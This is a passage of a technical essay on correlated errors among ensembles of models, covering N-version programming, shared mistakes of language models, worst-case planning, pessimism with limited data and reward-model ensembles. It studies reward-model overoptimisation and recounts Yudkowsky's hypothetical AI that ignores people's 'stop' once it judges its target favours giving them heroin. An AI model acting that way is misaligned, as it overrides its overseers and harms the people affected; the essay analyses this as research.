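*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input much more often than they would have if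 their failures were independent. In a conclusion quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment used only one programming problem. Extra versions can still be useful when their failures are not independent, but multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce joint failures.

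Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail. If n tests produce no joint failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the joint failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

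### Common mistakes in language models

In most of these tests, language models answer questions rather than estimate the values of plans, so they are not world models in the planner's sense. But researchers can give many of them the same questions, check the answers, and measure how often separately built systems are wrong on the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors,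 even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a measure of similarity has to remove that effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

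Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of questions. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, they exceed chance by 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Replacing weak models with strong ones should make a model set wrong less often, but it may also leave fewer private errors, which are the kind the worst-case rule can catch.

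Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss of independence as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the figure to 1.94. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses the same formula for 21 judges of product data, some of which are the same model with a different prompt, and gets about 2.6 votes.

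All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 per cent. On the other 22 items that they all got wrong, they chose different wrong labels. A planner that assumes some model is right whenever the models disagree would therefore be mistaken on those 22 items.

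Kohli also asked whether the joint failures came from hard items, using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Goel and colleagues likewise found that harder questions accounted for little of the similarity they measured. These results are consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ(x) measures how hard an input is for the population of versions, not for people. A question that people find easy can still have a high θ(x) for language models trained on similar text.

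### The rate at which every model fails

Effective votes usefully measure how much an average or a majority can improve on a single model. A worst-case planner can avoid a danger if only one model predicts it, as when model 3 alone kept the cargo ship off the direct route. How well the planner protects against danger therefore depends on how often all the models miss it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. A small example shows why. Three models, A, B and C, each assess four dangerous plans. The table lists, for each plan, the models that wrongly rate it as safe.

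| Plan | Wrong models in pool X | Wrong models in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model is wrong about two plans and each pair of models is wrong together about exactly one, so all the pairwise error correlations are zero. In pool X, a majority vote identifies only one of the four dangers, but every danger is predicted by at least one model. In pool Y, a majority vote identifies three dangers, but every model misses the danger in plan 4. Pool Y is therefore worse for a worst-case planner, even though its majority vote is more accurate.

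Chen measured the all-wrong rate directly in pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. In a pool of 18 models, all 18 failed on 5 of 63 difficult programming problems, or 7.9 per cent. Both rates are uncertain because the counts are small. The 95 per cent interval for mathematics is 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

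The format of the questions also made a large difference to how often every model failed. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, so the rate of shared failure is probably below 3 per cent, though not necessarily zero. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on the same 10. A model that does not know the answer has a fair chance of guessing it from a short list. A planner's models have to predict consequences without such a list, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

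Guessing also matters when interpreting a recent study of legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

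Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus can't recover this knowledge, because a vote does not reveal which model is right. A worst-case planner does not need to find that out, provided that the dissenting model gives the action a low value. The 98.4 per cent figure shows that dissent was common, but it cannot show that the dissenting models did better than guessing. If 15 models guessed independently, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, at least one would be correct 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^15 = 0.987).

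Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document that the models had not received, another was ambiguous and a third concerned a disputed doctrine. These three failures come from the test. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", options that the models tended to avoid, so those failures look like a habit that all the models share.

An all-wrong rate from a test also differs from a planner's risk because it counts every kind of error, including pessimistic ones that would leave the floor intact. A second difference is that the test uses a fixed set of questions, while the planner selects plans for their high scores.

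### The cost of a veto

Under worst-case planning, one correct model can stop a dangerous plan, but one wrong model can also stop a good one. In the law benchmark, all 15 models were right on only 31.1 per cent of the questions. If each question had been a good plan and each wrong answer an objection, about 69 per cent of the plans would have met at least one objection.

Adding models makes false alarms more frequent, and shared errors limit how much the extra models can help. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that every model overlooks a danger for a common reason, and that otherwise each has an independent 30 per cent chance of overlooking it. Suppose also that each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of predicting disaster for a good plan.

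| Models in the set | Chance that all overlook a danger | Chance of at least one false alarm about a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 22.6% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 53.7% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 92.3% |

The first few models make the planner much safer. After the fifth, adding more gives almost no further protection, because nearly all the remaining risk is shared, but it makes the planner reject more and more good plans. Even fifty similar models cannot reduce the shared 2 per cent, but a new model with different data or assumptions could.

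Under the maximin rule, a false alarm leads the planner to reject a good plan only if it lowers that plan's score below another plan's. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also ask its mentor when its pessimistic value is low, in which case a false alarm may do no more than take up the mentor's time. For a planner without a mentor, the usual remedy is to exclude models that seem implausible, but an excluded model may be the only one that predicts a real danger.

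## Whether the worst-case rule concentrates choice on shared errors

Worst-case planning works well against errors that only some of the models make, but it does nothing about errors that they all make. It may also make shared errors more common among chosen plans than among plans in general, because it favours plans on which the models agree, and models sometimes agree because they are all wrong in the same way.

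### The argument in four steps

No paper on planning seems to set out this worry in full for world models, but four steps are enough to state it:

1. The model set does not contain a correct model of the world.
2. Every model in the set overrates some of the available plans.
3. The worst-case rule lowers a plan's score when the models disagree about it and hardly changes the score when they agree.
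4. The planner therefore tends to choose plans on which the models agree, and these include the plans that they all overrate.

Even when a set omits the true model, a plan's worst-case score is a floor on its true value if at least one model rates the plan correctly or too low. For the floor to hold throughout the search, this must be true of every plan the planner considers, including plans unlike anything in the models' data. If the models all lack the same mechanism, a wide search will probably include some plans that they all overrate.

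The worst-case rule penalises disagreement because a plan's lowest prediction is its average prediction minus the gap between the two. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes the effect on a simulated four-legged robot, where small prediction errors quickly build up and make the robot unstable. Taking the minimum over an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, steered the planner towards movements that all the models predicted would go well. A cautious mix of minimum and median predictions did much better than an optimistic mix of median and maximum ones. Since this result doesn't compare caution with averaging, it can't show which of them leads to more shared error.

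The conclusion in step 4 is less secure, because models also agree about plans that they all predict correctly. In the shipping example, averaging chooses the direct route, where only model 3 predicts a storm, and the maximin rule chooses the coastal route, where none of the three models predicts the sandbank. The coastal route's consensus error is 39. The direct route's consensus error depends on whether the storm is real, though the models' predictions are the same either way. If the storm is real and the direct route would earn only 10, that route's consensus error is 55, so the maximin rule gives a lower consensus error and a higher profit, despite the sandbank. If there is no storm and the direct route would earn 90, its consensus error is −25, and the maximin rule has diverted the ship from a good route onto the sandbank.

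A shared error must also differ between plans to affect the choice. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied planners that predict the results of actions from camera images. In each situation, they ran 128 candidate plans in a simulator to find their real outcomes. Between 35 and 83 per cent of the variation in the models' errors came from error that was the same for every candidate in a situation, so it did not affect the ranking. In a cube-moving task, further training cut one model's prediction error by 23 per cent but did not improve the chosen plans. The training changed 80 per cent of the choices, but only 13 per cent got better and 16 per cent got worse.

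The minimum is more sensitive than the average to an error of this kind if only one model makes it. If one model rates every plan 50 too low, the average falls by the same amount for every plan, so the ranking doesn't change. But that model may then give the lowest prediction for every plan, in which case the worst-case planner ranks plans by that model alone. Lu and colleagues avoid such problems by putting all the models' scores on a common scale before combining them.

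### Yudkowsky's argument about uncertain values

The closest published statement of the argument is in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article about AI alignment, where Yudkowsky discusses values rather than world models. In his example, designers give an AI a formal target that they hope captures what people truly value. The AI is uncertain about this target and averse to risk, so it avoids outcomes that might be bad according to the target. The designers hope that the AI will be most uncertain where its estimate of the target departs furthest from people's true values.

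Yudkowsky objects that a search through a wide range of options will tend to select the exceptions to this hoped-for correlation. He says the AI may underestimate its uncertainty about the target, or it may be justifiably certain about a target that differs from what people value. He expects errors in the target to become the main problem as the AI learns more.

He illustrates this with a target defined in terms of human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as evidence about the target and avoids doing things they object to. A more advanced AI scans a brain, works out exactly what the target requires, and finds that it favours giving people heroin. The AI then learns nothing more from their shouts of "stop". The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty about the target protected people until it scanned the brain.

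In a worst-case planner, the gap between the models' average and lowest predictions plays the role of the AI's uncertainty. Underestimated uncertainty corresponds to models that agree about a plan by chance, and a wrong target corresponds to a shared error. More data will usually reduce private errors, but it won't add a mechanism that all the models lack. The gap for a plan can therefore shrink towards zero while its consensus error stays large, much as the AI's uncertainty disappeared after the brain scan.

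The analogy is imperfect because an AI can learn from observation that a world model is wrong, but not that its formal target is wrong. For example, a planner that tries the coastal route will discover the sandbank. This doesn't help much if the first attempt is disastrous, or if the planner only tries plans whose outcomes its models already predict well.

Yudkowsky also doubts that more caution would solve the problem. An AI cautious enough never to underestimate its uncertainty might never act. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the AI's search would find flaws in how they defined those cases. Designers of worst-case planners face a similar temptation when too many models rate good plans poorly, since removing models that seem implausible would give the planner more options.

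Yudkowsky does not claim that selection always goes badly. Arbital notes that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. If a measure and a goal are normally distributed and positively correlated, choosing the highest measure is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. A later post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, discusses those conditions. Yudkowsky also does not compare a cautious planner with one that averages. His argument gives a reason to expect a cautious planner to find plans for which its caution fails, but an averaging planner searches the same plans and could choose a worse one.

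### Counting the harmful plans that pass

The claim that worst-case planning concentrates choice on shared errors can mean three things. It can mean that whenever a plan does worse than the planner's floor, every model overrated it. It can mean that error favours the chosen plan more than the average plan. Or it can mean that the worst-case rule selects plans with more shared error than averaging across the models would.

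If an action's true value falls below the worst-case floor, every included model has overestimated it, because the floor is the lowest of their predictions. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show how often floors fail.

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and a plan passes if no model predicts harm. Every model misses the same five harmful plans, because all the models lack the mechanism that makes these plans harmful. Each model also has an independent 1 in 19 chance of missing each of the other 95, so it misses 10 harmful plans in total on average.

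| Models in the set | Harmful plans that pass, on average | Share of these due to shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.26 | 95% |
| 3 | 5.01 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 5.00 | over 99.99% |

With five models, the chance that all of them miss the same plan among the other 95 is about 1 in 26,000. Using five models instead of one has halved the number of harmful plans that pass, and the five that still pass because of shared error would also have passed with one model. Shared error now accounts for almost all the failures, but its proportion has risen only because the other failures have disappeared. Anyone who examines only the remaining failures might wrongly conclude that the worst-case rule leads planners towards shared errors.

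The harmful share of the passing plans also depends on how many harmless plans pass. If no model flags a harmless plan, as assumed so far, that share falls from 10 in 9,910 with one model to 5 in 9,905 with five. If each model instead independently flags 20 per cent of the harmless plans, about 7,920 harmless plans pass with one model and about 3,244 with five, so the harmful share rises from roughly 1 in 793 to 1 in 650.

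In this example, the harmful share rises whenever each model's false-alarm rate exceeds about 16 per cent. Shared errors then become more concentrated among the plans that pass, because the worst-case rule has removed harmless plans through private errors and kept the plans that every model overrates. It has not added any harmful plans. The risk also depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass, since it does not choose at random.

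### Flattering errors in the lowest prediction

The claim about flattering errors applies the optimizer's curse to a plan's lowest prediction. The error in that prediction is the consensus error minus the gap. If these errors are independent of the true values and across plans, and have the same average for every plan, then the chosen plan's expected error is at least as large as the average plan's, as it is with one model.

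*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) gives evidence of the effect in single world models. It studies planners that improve a sequence of actions over many rounds, using a model that predicts from images. In 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. More rounds of planning raised the model's confidence in the plan while the plan got worse.

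When a planner uses several models, a flattering error can come from a large consensus error or from a small gap. A small gap makes a plan look good compared with others, even if its consensus error is ordinary. Let a* be the plan with the highest lowest prediction, b the plan that is truly best, c the consensus error and g the gap. Since a* scores at least as high as b,

c(a*) − c(b) ≥ [T(b) − T(a*)] + [g(a*) − g(b)].

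This inequality needs no assumption about probabilities. It gives the minimum extra consensus error a worse plan must have before a worst-case planner will choose it over the best one. For a planner that averages, the gaps drop out of the inequality, and the extra consensus error must be at least as large as the whole loss in true value.

Suppose the southern detour would really earn 50, the coastal route 20 and the direct route 10. An averaging planner will prefer the coastal route to the detour only if the coastal route's consensus error is at least 30 larger than the detour's. The models disagree more about the detour, where the gap is 15, than about the coastal route, where it is 4. This difference of 11 lowers the threshold for the worst-case planner to 30 − 11 = 19. If the gaps were reversed, the threshold would be 30 + 11 = 41.

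A worst-case planner is easier to mislead than an averaging planner if the models disagree more about the best plan than about the overrated one, and harder to mislead in the opposite case. Whether the worst-case rule leads to more shared error overall depends on how consensus error and gap vary together across plans.

### A comparison with averaging

No published paper seems to make this comparison, so the calculation here is new and rests on its own simplified assumptions. It starts from an exact identity:

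lowest prediction = true value + consensus error − gap.

Suppose the true value, the consensus error and the gap are roughly jointly normal across plans, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true value is independent of the other two, which have correlation r. Each rule picks a plan whose score is two standard deviations above the average score.

For normal variables, each part of the chosen plan's score is expected to exceed its average by twice its covariance with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation. An averaging planner's score is the true value plus the consensus error. Its variance is 2, and its covariance with each part is 1. The chosen plan's true value and consensus error are therefore each expected to be 2/√2 = 1.41 above average.

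The worst-case score also subtracts the gap. Its variance is 3 − 2r, its covariance with the consensus error is 1 − r, and its covariance with the true value is 1. For the chosen plan, measured from the average plan,

expected consensus error = 2(1 − r) / √(3 − 2r),

expected true value = 2 / √(3 − 2r).

| Rule | Correlation between consensus error and gap | Consensus error of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan |
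|---|---|---|---|
| Average | any | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Lowest prediction | +0.8 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Lowest prediction | +0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Lowest prediction | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Lowest prediction | −0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The two rules give the same consensus error when the first formula equals √2, or 2r² − 2r − 1 = 0. The relevant solution is r = (1 − √3)/2, or about −0.37. The worst-case rule leads to more consensus error than averaging only if the correlation is below this value. If the gap varies half as much as the other quantities, the threshold is −0.22, and if it varies twice as much, the threshold is −0.50. The threshold is negative in every case, so the worst-case rule does not lead to more consensus error when error and disagreement are unrelated.

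The worst-case rule can reduce consensus error and still lead to a worse choice. With equal standard deviations, it gives a higher true value than averaging only if the correlation is above 0.5. Between −0.37 and 0.5, it chooses plans with less consensus error but also less true value. A gap that is only weakly related to the error acts largely as noise in the score, so the planner rejects some good plans merely because the models disagree about them.

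The calculation also shows that being overrated by every model is different from having a high shared error. Suppose the consensus error averages zero across plans and the gap averages 2. If the two are uncorrelated, every model overrates about 8 per cent of all plans. They all overrate the averaging planner's choice 32 per cent of the time and the worst-case planner's choice 65 per cent of the time. With a correlation of +0.5, these figures fall to 8 per cent for the averaging planner and 20 per cent for the worst-case planner, although the worst-case planner's choice has half the consensus error of the averaging planner's choice and the same true value.

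This happens because worst-case planning selects plans with high floors, and a plan's true value is more likely to fall below a high floor. In this model, the rule favours plans that every included world model overrates, but those plans need not be worse than the ones averaging would choose. A greater concern is that the planner relies on its floor, so it may act without asking for help if the floor looks high enough.

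The assumption of normality probably matters most for extreme errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the difference between the measure and the goal. If the tail is long, optimising the measure can become counterproductive.

For example, suppose the models predict 9,990 plans perfectly but overrate ten others by 10 standard deviations of true value. The best plan overall would be worth about 3.85, but an averaging planner picks one of the ten overrated plans, worth about 1.54 on average. If all the models agree about these ten plans, the worst-case planner makes the same choice. If the gap for each is also about 10, it avoids them. The correlation across all plans is a poor guide here because the few plans with very large errors determine the choice.

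### Which errors come with disagreement

Where models have little data, they have to extrapolate, and they often do so differently, so scarce data tend to produce both error and disagreement. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes high disagreement in an ensemble as a sign that its models are extrapolating beyond their training data. Their errors can go in either direction, but plans that the models underrate seldom rank near the top. Among the plans that look good, a large gap between estimates therefore tends to go with a large overestimate. This happens in Yudkowsky's ten-option example, which is why taking the lowest of five independent estimates helped so much there.

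The disagreement may still understate how much the data could mislead the models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that a standard ensemble trains all its members on the same dataset, so a misleading dataset affects every member. The members differ only because of random features of training, such as the initial settings. They measured this by generating 20 fresh datasets from a known curve and training ten networks on each. These networks' predictions varied more than those of a ten-member ensemble trained in the usual way. Scarce data can thus cause shared error as well as disagreement.

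When all the models omit the same mechanism, they make similar errors and so agree with each other. In the same study, part of the curve oscillated too quickly for the networks to fit. Regularisation, the use of training methods that favour simpler functions, caused all the members to smooth it out similarly, so the ensemble showed little uncertainty where its predictions were plainly wrong. Jiménez and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the networks could in principle represent the true function. Realizability in a large class of models therefore offers no protection if training never finds the correct model.

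Models can also agree because they share parts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a world model for a four-legged robot that has five output sections on top of one shared network. Any two of the five predictors share 89 per cent of their parameters, so they can disagree only about information that the shared network retains. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times as large as their disagreement implied. Five independently trained models gave uncertainty estimates that were twice as well calibrated a hundred steps ahead, but they were still far too confident.

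An omitted mechanism makes the correlation negative if the plans it affects are mostly those with small gaps. If it adds error to some plans regardless of how much the models disagree about them, the correlation stays near zero. Suppose there is plenty of data on coastal routes, all from before a sandbank formed, and very little on harmless routes further out. The models' predictions will agree for the coastal routes, which the sandbank has made dangerous, and differ for the safe ones.

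Private errors can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose four of five models predict a plan's value correctly and the fifth is 50 too low. The consensus error is −10, and the gap is 40. If the fifth model is instead 50 too high, the consensus error is +10 and the gap is 10. Frequent underestimates therefore make the correlation more negative, while occasional overestimates make it more positive. If private errors are independent and normal with the same spread for every plan, the average prediction is independent of the gap, so the correlation is zero.

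A correlation below −0.37 therefore requires the models to tend to agree more about the plans they overrate than about other plans, not just to share a blind spot. This can happen with old data on familiar routes or with many false alarms about good plans, but it doesn't follow from the four steps of the argument.

### The case for pessimism with limited data

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general reason to expect pessimism to help. They study a planner that has to choose a policy using a fixed set of past data and cannot collect more. Their central theorem puts an upper limit on its regret. If S(a) is any score for plan a, and b is the best plan, a simple case of the theorem is

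T(b) − T(chosen) ≤ [T(b) − S(b)] + the largest value of [S(a) − T(a)] over all plans.

The first term is the amount by which the score underrates the best plan, and the second is the largest overestimate of any plan. The theorem also allows a nearly best plan to replace b, if its shortfall from the best plan is added to the bound. Buckman and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error have very different effects. Keeping the first term small requires the score to be fairly accurate for only one good plan, while keeping the second small requires that it not greatly overrate any plan.

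Their clearest example has 1,000 actions that pay either 1 or 0. The first pays 1 99 per cent of the time, and each of the others does so 1 per cent of the time. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of every other. About ten of the bad actions will pay 1 on their only trial, giving them an average of 1, while the first action's average will almost certainly be slightly lower. A planner that picks the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad action, despite having excellent data on the good one.

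A pessimistic planner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each action's estimated value. If the tolerated chance of error is one in a thousand per action, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives an allowance of about 0.02 for the first action and 1.86 for each of the others. The first action then scores about 0.97, and the lucky bad actions score −0.86. The planner picks the good action because the most overestimated actions also have the least data, and so receive the largest allowances.

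Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks resemble this example. Bad policies are far more common than good ones, and most policies have little relevant data. A planner that ignores uncertainty is therefore likely to overrate several policies and choose one of them, which will probably be bad.

For the worst-case rule, S(a) is the lowest prediction, so the overestimate of a plan is its consensus error minus its gap. For an averaging planner, the overestimate is the consensus error alone. Since the gap is never negative, the largest overestimate under the worst-case rule can't exceed the largest under averaging. The worst-case rule's disadvantage is in the first term, because it underrates the best plan by an additional amount equal to that plan's gap. This disadvantage is small if the models agree about at least one good plan.

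This argument is a serious answer to the claim that the worst-case rule leads to more shared error than averaging. Where errors come mainly from scarce data, caution should remove many large overestimates and lose little value. But the argument compares upper limits on regret, and the rule with the lower limit can still do worse in a particular case. In the shipping example with a false alarm about the storm, averaging earns 90 and the worst-case rule earns 20.

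The theory also requires a measure of uncertainty that is, with high probability, at least as large as the actual error. Buckman and colleagues derive this measure from the amount of data and say that they focus on statistical errors. An omitted mechanism can make the actual error much larger than this measure. Buckman and colleagues also note that two existing methods compute their penalties from ensembles, an approach they do not consider well justified in theory. The same objection applies to taking the lowest of several predictions, since nothing ensures that the gap between the predictions is as large as the error.

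They also warn against "blind pessimism", which lowers every policy's score by the same amount and so leaves the choice unchanged. Pessimism helps only if it lowers scores more where the overestimate is larger, as it would if consensus error and gap were positively correlated.

Their experiments broadly support the theory. On a small grid of 64 squares, where they could calculate uncertainty directly, the planner with an uncertainty allowance did better than the other methods, including one that took the data at face value. They couldn't do this calculation for neural networks, so they tested a cruder penalty for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. It worked well in most of the four simple video games they used. But in Freeway it hardly improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the planner without pessimism came close to the best possible performance on some datasets.

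Lu and colleagues compare averaging and pessimism for world models more directly. They trained each existing model further in three separate runs, changing only the random seed, and averaged the scores of the three resulting copies. They then added a penalty of β times the standard deviation of those scores. With three models, this standard deviation is about the size of the gap, so a β of 1 resembles a worst-case rule. They compared each version with a single copy in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. The last column gives the share of the shortfall, relative to choosing with the true outcomes, that each version recovered.

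| Penalty on disagreement | Combinations in which it beat a single copy | Median gain, in percentage points of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 16 of 18 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 14 of 18 | 2.1 |
| β = 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.6 |
| β = 2 | 11 of 18 | 0.7 |

Averaging alone did best on these fixed sets of candidates, and stronger penalties did worse. The calculation above suggests one explanation, that disagreement was too weakly related to error to justify the penalty, though Lu and colleagues did not measure this correlation. The planner did better with a penalty when it could act, observe the result and plan again. In the only task on which they made this comparison, pushing a block to a target, it succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time with a β of 1 and 90.8 per cent without a penalty.

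Neither version could do much about errors the copies shared. Lu and colleagues estimated that, for the plans that were truly best, only 0 to 28 per cent of the error relevant to ranking was independent between two copies trained by the same method. Combining copies trained by three different methods raised this share and improved the choice of plan for all six pairs of model and task. The median improvement in plan choice was 2.2 points, but none of the six improvements was statistically significant on its own.

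## What experiments with ensembles show

Whether worst-case planning leads to more shared error than averaging depends on how the models' errors and disagreements vary together, which we can only find out by measuring. The best measurements come from ensembles of reward models and panels of language models that act as judges, rather than from planners with rich world models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses from a language model people will prefer. Researchers can score thousands of responses with an ensemble or panel, pick the response with the best combined score, and check how good it really is.

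Much of the argument also applies to this setting. Consensus error and gap keep their definitions if we treat each response as a plan, each reward model's score as V_k, and the response's real quality as T. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind reward models, treats the exploitation of a reward model as a problem of decision-making with a misspecified model. The reward model is trained on one distribution of responses, but optimisation then produces a different one, on which the model may not be accurate. A planner has the same problem when it searches beyond its models' data.

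These experiments lack other features of planning. A reward model scores a finished text, so its errors do not build up over a long chain of predicted events. A bad response usually does little harm, so researchers can try many. Several of these studies also measure quality only with a larger learned model.

### Reward models with a known truth

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging with the worst-case rule in a setting where a reward model with 7 billion parameters defined the true quality of every response. That model's preferences between pairs of responses became the training data for much smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seed,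 which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues also reversed 25 per cent of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They then used two kinds of search. Best-of-n sampling, which they ran with n as high as 12,500, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, adjusts the language model in many small steps to raise the combined score of its responses.

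Coste and colleagues looked for overoptimisation, in which the measured score keeps rising while true quality starts to fall. They argue that averaging the members' scores cannot prevent it if one member overrates a response, but that taking the minimum helps to prevent it as long as at least one member does not. Under the same condition, the lowest score is a floor under true quality, but overoptimisation can still occur above that floor. If the lowest score rises from 1 to 5 while true quality falls from 10 to 6, the score never exceeds true quality, but the search has still made the response worse.

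In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance caused no overoptimisation with either kind of label, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimisation and gave the best final quality, but they eliminated overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

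Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times under averaging but only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the search among responses on which the members agreed, as expected from the third step of the argument for concentration. In this experiment, those responses were generally better.

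The set-up makes this result more likely because it leaves few sources of shared error. All the members learn from the same reversed labels, but random reversals do not systematically favour any kind of response. The true quality is also the output of a neural network, which other networks may learn to predict more easily than human judgement. The members do share a pretrained model, which Coste and colleagues did not vary.

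### Members with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text that each copy learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on data labelled by people, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. From these they built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the source.

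On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more about which response was best. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest reward models picked the same one as best 57 per cent of the time if they shared pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not.

Shared pretraining can hide much of a model's error. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winner an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. The model's score was 0.53 above that of the models with different pretraining but only 0.25 above that of the models with the same pretraining, so the comparison with the same pretraining left out more than half of the apparent error. An error common to all 25 models would not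 appear in either comparison.

Taking the minimum also required the reward models' scores to be comparable. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt fits the data equally well. Without a correction, the minimum might always come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

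They compared the combined scores in best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidates for the Reddit summaries and 32 for the assistant. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the original language model. The ensembles are those whose members had different pretraining.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Average of five | Minimum of five |
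|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, medium | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, large | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, small | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, medium | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, large | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

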